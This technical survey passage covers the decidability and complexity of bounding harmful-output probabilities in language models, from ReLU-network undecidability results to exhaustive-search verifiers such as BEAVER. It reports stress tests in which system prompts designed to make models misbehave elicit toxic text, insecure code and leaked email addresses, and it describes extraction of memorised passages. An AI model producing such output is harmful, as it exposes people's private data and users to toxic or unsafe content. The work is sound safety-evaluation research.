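Chen and colleagues also proved that no program can decide whether two networks give every text the same probability, even if both networks are consistent. Their proof uses a network that stops with probability 1/2 after every letter, except at step T, when the machine halts and the probability is 0.73. This network is consistent whether or not the machine halts, and it matches a network with a constant stopping probability of 1/2 only if the machine never halts. So a developer who has proved a bound for one network cannot, in general, check that a compressed copy has exactly the same probabilities. In this example the difference hardly matters for safety, because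 it affects only texts of T or more letters, whose total probability is 2^−T.

### No computable limit on length

For consistent networks, the program that lists texts always finishes, but nobody can calculate in advance how long it might take. Chen and colleagues proved that no computable function of a network's size bounds the length of the network's most probable string.

Suppose such a function g existed. To find out whether a Turing machine halts, a program could build the corresponding network, measure its size s, and run the machine for g(s) steps. If the machine halts after T steps, the network is consistent and its most probable string has 3T + 5 letters, so T must be less than g(s). A machine still running after g(s) steps would therefore never halt. The program would solve the halting problem, so g cannot exist.

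The proof in the paper uses busy beaver numbers. The busy beaver number for n is the most steps that any halting Turing machine with n rule states and two tape symbols takes when started on an empty tape. These numbers eventually outgrow every computable function. For five states the number is 47,176,870, so the corresponding network's most probable string is about 141.5 million letters long. The network is consistent, and that string still has a probability of about 0.257.

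Unlike a small automaton, a small consistent ReLU network can assign probability 1/4 to a string that is too long to generate in practice.

### Which models always stop

Which kinds of recurrent network are consistent was an open problem when Marzouk wrote in 2020. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact condition for consistency, which it calls tightness. A model is consistent if and only if its chance of stopping at each step, given that it has not stopped earlier, equals 1 at some step or adds up to infinity over all steps.

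The chance of stopping can therefore shrink towards zero in a consistent model, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite and the model always stops eventually. When Chen and colleagues' network simulates a machine that never halts, the chances add up to only about 0.14. The condition doesn't contradict the undecidability result, because no program can check it for every ReLU network.

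Du and colleagues proved that recurrent networks are always consistent if their neurons have bounded values, as tanh neurons do (between −1 and 1). Bounded neurons give bounded scores, so the chance of stopping at each step never falls below some positive number δ. A text of L tokens then has probability at most (1 − δ)^L, so any text with probability above τ has fewer than ln(1/τ)/δ tokens. For a tanh network, a program can calculate a suitable δ from the weights and use it to compute this length limit, so the single-output question is decidable.

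This limit may still be too large to use. With a one-letter alphabet, scores between −5 and 5, and τ = 10^-6, it is about 300,000 letters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, scores between −10 and 10, and the same τ, it is about 3 × 10^14 tokens, and there are far too many texts up to that length to search exhaustively.

Chen and colleagues' networks use a softmax output, although Cotterell and colleagues suggest that the undecidability of consistency concerns networks without one. The undecidability comes from the ReLU neurons, whose values can grow without limit, which lets the probability of stopping fall so quickly.

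Training does not guarantee consistency either. Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer ReLU network trained on the single text "a". The network has a probability of about 0.15 of writing forever, but training leaves it unchanged because the gradient, which training follows to improve the weights, is exactly zero. They chose the weights to produce this effect, so the example does not show how often ordinary training would end this way.

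Du and colleagues also proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers are always consistent. Their internal values stay bounded however long the text becomes, so the chance of stopping at each step again has a positive minimum. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) likewise describes the usual model families as tight. These proofs concern the model's own softmax probabilities, but many deployed systems discard improbable tokens before sampling. If they discard the end-of-text token at every step, the reply never ends.

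### Fixed precision and an output limit

For a recurrent network, undecidability requires both exact arithmetic and unlimited output. Deployed systems have neither.

Chen and colleagues note that their networks need only simple weights, but the neurons' values can need any number of binary digits, because a stack of k symbols takes up 2k digits and the simulated machine may need a stack of any height. *On the Representational Capacity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with unlimited computing time, recurrent language models with rational weights can simulate Turing machines that make random choices, provided the next symbol and the random choice together determine each move. Nowak and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what real networks can do, because real networks have to process a token at every step.

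The simulation soon fails in ordinary computer arithmetic. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, which can hold a stack of only about 12 symbols. The counter fails later, at 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that value doesn't change the stored number.

A network with fixed precision has finitely many hidden states, as does any model with a fixed-size memory, including a state-space model. Every such model is equivalent to a generating automaton, so the limit of (n+1)²/p letters applies again, and a program can decide the single-output question even with unlimited output. It can also decide consistency, using the same test as for any generating automaton. But a network with 1,000 neurons of 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000 states, or about 10^4,816, so neither method is practical without a shortcut.

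An output limit alone makes the question decidable, even with exact arithmetic, but it also changes which texts are probable. If a system cuts off Chen and colleagues' non-halting network after 1,000 letters, the string of 1,000 a's gets the 0.86 probability that the endless reply had before. The answer to the single-output question with τ = 0.12 is then yes, although no string the network would finish on its own is above the threshold. The harm test therefore has to cover cut-off replies as well as finished ones.

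Checking can still be slow in the worst case. Marzouk proved that checking whether a ReLU network matches a given automaton on all texts up to length m is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time method exists. The input gives m in binary, so adding a few digits to m allows a much longer simulation. With a one-letter alphabet and a limit of a million tokens, a program only has to run the network for a million steps. With a larger alphabet, the number of texts also grows exponentially with their length. Chen and colleagues proved that the single-output question is NP-complete for consistent networks with outputs of polynomial length.

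Recent work on verification includes such limits from the start. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) caps the length of both prompts and outputs, which makes its questions decidable but still hard. For BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues assume that generation ends with probability 1 and note that a maximum length guarantees this.

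## One string and the total over many strings of bounded length

With a limit on output length, both fixed-prompt questions can be decided by listing every reply. How much a program can improve on this depends on the question and on the size of τ. Both questions are hard even for models that, unlike hidden Markov models, can produce each sequence of tokens in only one way.

### A model that checks a formula

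Pachet and Roy prove this with a model that writes a random setting of a SAT formula's variables and then checks it. For a formula with m variables, it works as follows:

1. The model writes m bits, each of them 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. A 1 in position i makes variable v_i true.
2. If the bits satisfy the formula, the model stops at once.
3. If they don't, the model writes one more symbol, b0 or b1 with probability 1/2 each, and then stops.

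The next-token probabilities are easy to calculate, since the only real work is checking one setting of the variables. For the formula (v1 or v2) and (not v1 or v2), which is true exactly when v2 is true, the model can write six strings:

| Bits | Formula satisfied? | Complete strings | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | yes | 01 | 1/4 |
| 11 | yes | 11 | 1/4 |
| 00 | no | 00b0, 00b1 | 1/8 |
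| 10 | no | 10b0, 10b1 | 1/8 |

If the formula had no solution, every string would have probability 1/8. So some string reaches 1/4 exactly when the formula has a solution. For m variables, the threshold is 2^-m. A fast method for deciding whether some string reaches a given threshold would therefore solve SAT. Anyone can check a proposed string quickly, so the problem is NP-complete, even though the harm test here classifies every text as harmful.

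The same model shows that totals are hard to compute. The strings of length 3, counting the end token, are "01" and "11", and their total probability is 1/2. In general, the total probability of the strings of length m + 1 is the number of solutions divided by 2^m. Multiplying this total by 2^m gives the number of solutions, so computing the total exactly is #P-hard.

A harm test can recognise this set of strings just by counting tokens. For a hidden Markov model, the total would then be easy to compute, because a program only has to track how likely each state is at each length. In a general autoregressive model, every next-token probability can depend on the whole text so far, and no short summary can replace that text. For example, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) write in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* that it is intractable to compute the exact probability that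 a text of fixed length ends in the word "love", a result they credit to a 1993 paper by Roth.

They point to a second difficulty when the harm test is itself a neural network. A program can break a list of forbidden phrases into small parts and reuse the work across many texts, but nobody knows how to do this for a neural classifier. The problem remains intractable even if the classifier is a single neuron.

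Even approximate answers to the single-output question can be hard to find. The probabilities 1/4 and 1/8 differ only by a factor of two, but the ratio is much larger if the model writes 100 random bits after a failed check instead of one symbol. Each string that fails the check then has probability 2^-(m+100), while a solution still has 2^-m. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to find a string whose probability is within a factor of a billion of the highest.

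### The same result for a small network

Pachet and Roy's model can be any fast program, which leaves open whether neural networks are easier to check. Chen and colleagues' NP-completeness result for consistent ReLU networks shows that the single-output question is hard even with one layer of neurons.

Their proof starts from another NP-complete problem, 0-1 integer programming. The problem is to decide whether n variables can each be 0 or 1 so that k given inequalities with whole-number coefficients all hold. SAT clauses can be written as such inequalities. For example, "v1 or v2" becomes v1 + v2 ≥ 1, and "(not v1) or v2" becomes v1 ≤ v2.

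The network writes n bits with nearly equal chances of 0 and 1, and uses two neurons to test each inequality. Let s be the amount by which the bits exceed the inequality's limit, so the inequality holds if s is 0 or less. One neuron computes ReLU(1 − s) and the other computes ReLU(−s). Since s is a whole number, the first output minus the second is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The sum of these differences is d, the number of inequalities that hold. After n bits, the network stops with probability (d + 1)/(k + 2). At every other length its chance of stopping is tiny, so only strings of n bits can have high probability.

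The strings "01" and "11" satisfy both inequalities above, so the network stops after them with probability 3/4, and each has a total probability of about 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.19. The strings "00" and "10" satisfy one inequality each and have a probability of about 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. In general, some string has a probability above roughly 2^-n × k/(k + 2) exactly when all the inequalities can hold at the same time.

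The highest probability is proportional to 1 plus the largest number of inequalities that can hold at once. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate that number arbitrarily closely, so the same is true of the highest probability. Theorists call such problems APX-hard.

### A fixed threshold helps with only one of the questions

Both proofs use thresholds near 2^-n. With 300 variables, that is about 5 × 10^-91, far below any threshold a developer would choose. The single-output question is much easier for a fixed threshold τ, because a search can discard every prefix with probability τ or lower. This leaves at most L/τ prefixes for replies of up to L tokens, so the search takes polynomial time if the model and the harm test are fast.

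The total-harm question stays hard even when τ is 1/2. Theorists have known for over 40 years that it is hard to decide whether at least half of all settings of a formula's variables satisfy it. This problem, Majority-SAT, is complete for PP, the class of questions about whether most outcomes of a fast random process have some property. In Pachet and Roy's model, Majority-SAT becomes the question of whether the strings of length m + 1 have total probability at least 1/2.

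A program that only compares totals with 1/2 is enough to find the exact total. Suppose a model's harmful texts have an unknown total probability q. A developer builds a second model that begins with a fair coin toss. On heads it imitates the first model, and on tails it writes a harmful text with probability r, which the developer chooses. The second model's harmful total is (q + r)/2, which is at least 1/2 exactly when q is at least 1 − r. By changing r, the developer can compare q with any number between 0 and 1. In Pachet and Roy's model, about m comparisons find the exact number of solutions, because each one halves the remaining range. *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time* (Akmal and Williams, 2021) describes the equivalent construction for formulas.

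Their main result is an exception. If every clause has at most k alternatives, for some fixed k, a program can decide in linear time whether at least half of all settings satisfy the formula, and the same holds for any other fixed fraction. With three alternatives per clause, each clause rules out at least 1/8 of the settings. Six clauses with no variables in common therefore leave at most (7/8)^6 of them, or 45%, so the answer is no. If a formula doesn't contain six such clauses, there is a set of at most 15 variables that includes at least one from every clause, and the algorithm uses this fact.

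Akmal and Williams proved that adding one clause of unlimited length to this easy case makes the problem PP-complete again if the other clauses can have four alternatives. A general autoregressive model can check formulas with clauses of any length, so a developer would benefit from the easy case only after showing that the model and the harm test are similarly restricted.

The any-prompt version corresponds to a harder problem, called E-MAJ-SAT. The problem is to decide whether the first few variables, which represent the prompt, can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables satisfy the formula. For general formulas, this is intractable even for a computer that can count the solutions of any formula in one step.

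Near ties make the total-harm question hard at τ = 1/2. In Pachet and Roy's model with 300 variables, a formula that exactly half of all settings satisfy and a formula with one fewer solution give totals that differ by 2^-300. A developer rarely needs to tell such cases apart. The share of harmful replies among tens of thousands of samples will almost certainly be within 0.01 of the true total, regardless of reply length or vocabulary size. That is accurate enough to tell a total of 0.24 from a threshold of 0.1, but not to check whether a total is below a threshold of 10^-9.

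### Why long replies fall below any threshold

For a fixed threshold τ, the question about a single string is easier than the question about the total over many strings, but almost every long reply has a probability below any plausible threshold, whether or not the model is safe.

How far below depends on the uncertainty at each token, which information theory measures in bits. A fair coin toss between two tokens has one bit of uncertainty, or entropy. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved that for long texts written by a language model, the average number of bits by which each token lowers the text's probability is almost certainly close to the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Unlike older theorems of this kind, theirs doesn't assume that the statistics of the text stay the same throughout, so it applies to real language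 models.

At one bit per token, a typical reply of 1,000 tokens therefore has a probability of about 2^-1000, or 10^-301. Measurements suggest that one bit is a reasonable round number. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated the effective number of choices that a model has at each token, which is 2 when the entropy is one bit. The last column below extends their averages to a reply of 1,000 tokens:

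| Model and task | Choices per token | Bits per token | Typical probability of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, science exam questions | 1.23 | 0.30 | 10^-90 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, science exam questions | 1.28 | 0.36 | 10^-107 |
| A model tuned on human preferences, story writing | 2.17 | 1.12 | 10^-336 |
| The same model before any tuning, story writing | 4.05 | 2.02 | 10^-607 |

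These figures are rough, partly because Yang and colleagues found that the number of choices usually falls as a reply gets longer, so a long reply may be more probable than the average suggests. They also sampled with settings that discard improbable tokens, and used a lower temperature for the exam questions, which makes the most probable tokens even more probable. But even the most predictable model in the table gives a typical long reply a probability about 80 orders of magnitude below 10^-9, the threshold in Emde and colleagues' example of a busy chatbot. The probability of a typical reply drops below 10^-9 after about 100 tokens with 1.23 choices per token, and after about 27 tokens with 2.17.

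Suppose a model always answers a certain prompt with working instructions for a weapon, choosing at random between two equally good words at each of 1,000 positions. Each reply has probability 2^-1000, which is below any realistic threshold, so the answer to the single-output question is no, even though the total probability of harmful text is 1. A limit of 10^-9 on each of the 2^1000 harmful texts would only limit the total to about 10^292, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

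### When one long string is likely

A limit on the probability of any single text is more informative when the harm lies in an exact string, such as a password or a copyrighted passage. Models memorise some of their training data, and a memorised passage can be very probable even if it is long.

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact words that follow in the novel. The model drew each token from the 40 most probable ones, a common way of generating text. The probability was 0.1431, or about one in seven.

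Even here, the probability of a single string leaves out much of the risk. Two slightly altered versions of the passage had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, which brought the total for all three strings to 0.3579. In some other cases, the exact text had probability 0, but the total with near-copies was over 0.85. This can happen because a text has probability 0 if even one of its tokens is outside the top 40, while a version with a different token in that position may still be very likely.

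Computing the exact total over all near-copies is impractical because a 50-token passage, with a vocabulary of 32,000, has more than 10^12 versions with at most two tokens replaced. Sampling takes a lot of computation if the total is small. Cooper and colleagues estimate that measuring a total of 0.001 reliably takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

Their alternative is beam search, which extends a fixed number of prefixes by one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones. The program then adds up the exact probabilities of the near-copies it has found. With 20 prefixes, this takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For one passage and Llama 2 7B, it gave a total of about 0.01, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. For OLMo 2 32B on text from Wikipedia, 2.57% of passages reached a probability of 0.001 when near-copies were included, compared with 1.42%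 for exact copies alone.

The result is a sound lower bound, because every text in the sum is a real near-copy with a known probability. It can prove that a model is too likely to reproduce a passage, but not that the model is safe, because the search discards prefixes without bounding their probability.

### One text, many token sequences

Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of one token sequence, but a reader sees only characters, and many token sequences can spell the same text. Llama 2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turns the word "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens". The model could also produce the word as "Tok", "en" and "s", or as any of 52 token sequences in all. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that more than 10^267 token sequences spell the paper's abstract.

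The tokenizer always maps a given text to the same token sequence, called the canonical one. Models train on canonical sequences but also give every other sequence some probability. The true probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its token sequences, much as a string's probability in a hidden Markov model is a sum over paths.

Geh and colleagues proved that this sum is #P-hard to compute and that finding the most likely token sequence for a given text is NP-complete. Their proof encodes a formula in how a text splits into tokens. The text repeats "abc" once for each variable, followed by one "d" for each clause. The vocabulary lets each "abc" split only as "a" and "bc", which makes the variable true, or as "ab" and "c", which makes it false. The model gives each "d" a probability of 0.9 if the split satisfies the corresponding clause, and a much lower one if it doesn't.

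For the two-variable formula above, the text is "abcabcdd", which can be tokenized in four ways. The two token sequences that make v2 true each have probability (0.45 × 0.9)² × 0.9² ≈ 0.133, and the other two each have less than half that. Checking whether any sequence exceeds a threshold between these probabilities therefore determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

If τ applies to texts rather than token sequences, a harmful text is no longer a quickly checkable proof that the model gives it probability above τ, because the checker may have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of token sequences. Checking only the canonical sequence gives a lower bound on the text's probability.

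The error was usually small on real models. Geh and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mamba 130M, a state-space model. They ran their search on longer and longer pieces of one English sentence. It never found a token sequence more probable than the canonical one, though it soon became too slow to finish. They also estimated the full sum for a set of exam answers by sampling, and the estimate was never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability.

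The canonical sequence was not always the most probable one. For the word "tongueless", Gemma's canonical sequence had 47% of the word's probability, while the split into "tongue" and "less" had 52%. For "Hypnopaturist", the canonical sequence had 0.04%, and another had 99.5%. An inspector who looked only at the canonical sequence would underestimate that word's probability by a factor of about 2,500. When the models wrote freely, the share of non-canonical output grew with length, and most of the non-canonical output was code or non-English text. A harm test that covers such text therefore has more reason to count the non-canonical sequences.

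A developer can remove the problem by changing how the model generates text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for byte-pair encoding, the most common type of tokenizer. Under this encoding, every beginning of a canonical sequence is also canonical. A program can therefore test each possible next token as the model writes, set the probability of any token that would make the sequence non-canonical to zero, and rescale the rest. Each text then has exactly one token sequence, and its probability is again a single product. The rescaling changes the model's probabilities, so any bound applies only to the modified system.

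The total-harm question doesn't need this change. Its total already includes every token sequence that spells a harmful text, as long as the harm test is based on the characters and the program doesn't skip non-canonical sequences.

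## Searching a real model's replies to one prompt exhaustively

Given one prompt and a fixed probability threshold, a program can build a tree of a model's possible replies and stop following a branch once its probability falls below the threshold. Researchers first used such exact searches on neural networks in machine translation, where they wanted the single most probable output. Safety testing usually needs the total probability of harmful replies, which takes more computation to find.

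### The most probable translation

A neural translation model is an autoregressive model whose prompt is the sentence to translate. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Their program starts with a translation from beam search. It then explores the tree of possible translations one branch at a time, discarding any prefix less probable than the best complete translation so far. De la Higuera and Oncina's search for automata discards prefixes by the same rule but does not explore the tree one branch at a time.

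The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and almost always empty for sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search with ten prefixes missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time, and these errors made the system usable. On a standard quality score, beam search scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1.

The empty translation also helped the search finish. It is a complete output that the program can check first, and its probability is often high enough to rule out most other branches. When Stahlberg and Byrne required a minimum length, the search became much slower. They gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one CPU and reported results for 73% of the test set.

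In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran the same kind of search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions as prompts. The empty reply was the most probable one for 70.7% of prompts with the base model LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions.

A model can behave this way even if its training was perfect. In Yoshida and colleagues' example, a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and a small share of the training data has one of ten bad outputs in place of the abstract. If that share is above 7.9 × 10^-30, a model that has learned the frequencies exactly will give its highest probability to a bad output, even when the share is so small that nobody sampling from the model would ever see one. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines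 the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, found that this problem affects translation, where a sentence has many good outputs, but not grammar correction, where it has few. The number of good outputs also affects how much computation exact search takes.

An inspector who checked only a model's most probable reply would therefore often be checking an empty text.

### A tree with two bounds

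A search for the total probability of harm has to keep track of the branches it abandons, because together they may hold most of the probability, whereas a search for the most probable reply can ignore them.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) searches a model's replies to one prompt with a tool called LLMchecker. At each step, the tool keeps the most probable next tokens until they cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number, and it pools the rest as unknown. The kept tokens form a tree of possible replies, and the tool calculates the exact probability of harm within that tree. If the kept tokens cover 90% of the probability at every step, the pool holds 65% of the total after 10 tokens and 97% after 32, so the model could still be likely to produce harmful text even if the tree contains none.

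BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, extends the tree at each step from the most probable unfinished prefix. It runs the model once on that prefix and adds a branch for each possible next token. It runs the harm test on finished replies. The ends of the branches, which are finished replies and unfinished prefixes, form the frontier.

At every point in the search, the total probability of 1 is split among the harmful replies found so far, the harmless replies found so far, and everything still unresolved. The harmful part is a lower bound on the probability of harm, and adding the unresolved part to it gives an upper bound.

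The toy model from the beginning, with its tokens a and b, shows how the bounds close. Replies have at most two tokens and are harmful if they end in b. For the first prompt, the search needs three model calls:

| Model calls | Prefix expanded | Harmful | Harmless | Unresolved | Bounds on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | nothing yet | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 to 0.90 |
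| 2 | a | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.06 to 0.36 |
| 3 | b | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.24 |

The first call finds the empty reply, with probability 0.1, and two unfinished prefixes, "a" at 0.6 and "b" at 0.3. The second call expands "a" because it is more probable, and this finishes the replies "a", "aa" and "ab". A developer with a threshold of 0.4 could then stop, since the probability of a harmful reply cannot exceed 0.36. A developer with a threshold of 0.1 needs the third call, which shows that the model fails.

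If a harm test counts every reply containing a forbidden string as harmful, however the reply continues, BEAVER can take a shortcut and count a whole branch as harmful as soon as the string appears. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model answers a request to list files with shell commands, and the test forbids commands such as "rm", which deletes files. Without the shortcut, the search stops after eight calls with harm between 0.09 and 0.42, which is inconclusive for a threshold of 0.1. With it, the search takes three fewer calls and raises the lower bound to 0.17. The shortcut would be wrong for the toy model, where "b" is harmful but "ba" is not.

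### How many model calls the search needs

BEAVER stops when no unresolved prefix has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that, for every ε, expanding the most probable prefix first reaches this point with the fewest model calls of any method that starts with an empty tree and expands one prefix per call.

The proof relies on the fact that a prefix is never more probable than its beginning. If a method has not expanded some prefix with probability above ε, then that prefix, or a shorter beginning of it, is still on the frontier with probability above ε. So every method must expand every prefix above ε before it can stop. BEAVER expands only those, because it always expands the most probable prefix on the frontier and stops when none there is above ε.

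The theorem is about the tolerance, not harm. A method that correctly guessed where the harmful replies were could prove a prompt risky with fewer calls.

The worst-case cost follows from the earlier limit of fewer than 1/ε such prefixes at each length. If replies have at most L tokens, an unfinished prefix has between 0 and L − 1 tokens, so the search makes fewer than L/ε calls:

| Maximum reply length | Tolerance | Calls, fewer than |
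|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.01 | 1,600 |
| 32 tokens | 0.001 | 32,000 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.000001 | 1,000,000,000 |

In Wadhwa and colleagues' code experiments, with 32 prompts running in parallel, each call took about 4 milliseconds on average. At that speed, a billion calls for one prompt would take about seven weeks.

Searching a real model's replies takes far fewer calls than the worst case. With 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, searching the replies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, took an average of 1,161 calls on prompts about code (3.6% of the worst case) and 561 on prompts that invite toxic language (1.8%).

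But reaching the tolerance does not make the bounds tight. Each unresolved piece has a probability of at most ε, and there may be a great many pieces. For the same model, the average gap between the bounds shrank slowly:

| Tolerance | Calls, code | Gap, code | Calls, toxicity | Gap, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

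Each tenfold reduction in ε took five to seven times as many calls. Even at ε = 0.0001, more than 15% of the probability was unresolved. By then the search had tested every reply with a probability above 0.0001. That answers the single-output question for that threshold, so the unresolved probability affects only the total-harm question.

Longer replies widen the gap. At the 2.17 choices per token that Yang and colleagues measured for story writing with a tuned model, the probability of a typical prefix falls below one in a thousand after 9 tokens and below one in a million after 18. A search of 1,000-token stories with a tolerance of one in a million could therefore make a huge number of calls and still leave nearly all the probability unresolved.

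### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined an ordinary benchmark request with a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave.

- In the privacy task, the model has to complete a list of email addresses, and a reply is harmful if it contains one of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's email. Replies have at most 16 tokens, and the search had a tolerance of 0.01 and a budget of 500 calls per prompt.
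- In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program, and a set of pattern-matching rules decides whether the result is insecure. Replies have at most 32 tokens, with a tolerance of 0.001 and a budget of 2,500 calls.
- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence, and a reply is harmful if a classifier called Detoxify gives it or any prefix of it a score of at least 0.5. The limits are the same as for code.

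BEAVER labels a prompt "risky" if it has proved that more than 10% of replies are harmful, and "safe" if it has proved that at least 90% are acceptable. Otherwise the prompt stays "open". "Safe" is a weak label, because a chatbot that answered 10 requests a second and just met this standard would produce one harmful reply a second on average.

| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: open |
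|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

On toxicity, BEAVER certified only one of 300 prompts as safe for Gemma and Llama, and none for Qwen2.5. This was mainly because most of these prompts were risky, as the search proved, rather than because of the search's limits. On average, these three models gave at least 61% of their probability to toxic replies. On code, 40% to 54% of prompts were left undecided, so the method's limits matter more there.

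The privacy task was much easier because the replies are short and a few addresses hold most of the probability. BEAVER averaged 15 to 26 calls per prompt and left at most 52 of the 300 prompts unresolved. It found 145 to 162 risky prompts per model.

Checking one code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes. A GPU could check all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes by running 32 at a time, though Llama needed two GPUs. On toxicity, the Detoxify classifier took up 73% of the running time, so a slower harm test, such as a large language model acting as judge, could dominate the running time.

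Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier that had the same budget. The sampling verifier draws complete replies and adds the exact probability of each new one to the harmful or harmless total. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on code, with fewer calls. On privacy the two methods gave nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many calls.

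The factor of 7.6 comes from requiring certainty. 2,500 calls are enough for at least 78 replies of 32 tokens. If most of them are toxic, as they were for three of these models, an ordinary statistical test shows beyond reasonable doubt that the rate is above 10%. The sampling verifier can't use that evidence, because it counts only the probabilities of the replies it has drawn, and those are tiny.

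BEAVER's proof covers only the probabilities from one run. Between two runs with identical settings, 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts changed category, because the software serving the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. A prompt near the threshold therefore needs a margin for numerical error.

One risky prompt is enough to answer the any-prompt question with yes, but answering no from tests alone would require testing every possible prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues make a statistical claim about the larger collections from which they drew their prompts. For example, they have 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy collection are risky for each of the five models.

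### Why safety is harder to prove than risk

At a threshold of 0.1, BEAVER can prove that a prompt is risky once it finds harmful replies with a total probability just above 0.1, even if the other 90% is unresolved. To prove that a prompt is safe, it has to find harmless replies with a total probability of 0.9, because unresolved and harmful replies together can then total at most 0.1.

The code results for Qwen3-4B show this effect. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, which required a longer search, the number of prompts proved risky rose only from 100 to 108, while the number proved safe rose from 24 to 93.

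A stricter threshold makes the difference larger. If τ is 10^-9, finding harmful replies with a total probability just above one in a billion proves risk, but a proof of safety has to account for all but a billionth of the probability. BEAVER's standard settings make such a safety proof impossible because, to save memory and time, they drop the least probable tokens at each step and count their probability as unresolved. The dropped probability averaged 2.4% on code and 1.8% on toxicity, so on a typical prompt these settings could not prove that the probability of harm is below even 1%.

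Harm tests add to the imbalance. The search can count a whole branch as harmful once a toxic word appears, but it has to follow harmless replies to the end because a later token may be toxic.

BEAVER often cannot certify even a refusal as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chains are too long to search, so the team sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts and ran BEAVER on the answer that follows each one. On toxicity, one model decided to refuse in 103 chains, and BEAVER certified the answer as safe for 45 of them. The other model decided to refuse in 301 chains, and BEAVER certified only one answer. It proved few of the answers risky, 6 for the first model and 9 for the second. BEAVER could not settle the rest, because a model can word a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance.

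A developer can reduce the unresolved part by making the model less random. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the test of Qwen3-4B with different sampling settings:

| Sampling settings | Code: open | Code: calls | Toxicity: open | Toxicity: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 144 | 1,134 | 104 | 558 |
| Lower temperature (0.7) and only the most probable tokens | 9 | 305 | 21 | 304 |
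| Always the most probable token | 0 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

With the second group of settings, BEAVER certified 189 code prompts and 234 toxicity prompts as safe. Many deployed systems use similar settings, so exhaustive search is more practical for them than the main results suggest. But the guarantee holds only for the settings tested, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can change them.

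### Bounds from one side

Some methods are designed only to find harm, not to prove safety. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree but steer towards harmful replies. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model and average the internal activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. They score each prefix by combining its probability with how closely its activations point in that direction, then expand the prefix with the highest score.

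The sum of the probabilities of the harmful replies found is a lower bound on the total probability that the model gives a harmful reply to the prompt. If the search is steered poorly, the bound is low but still correct.

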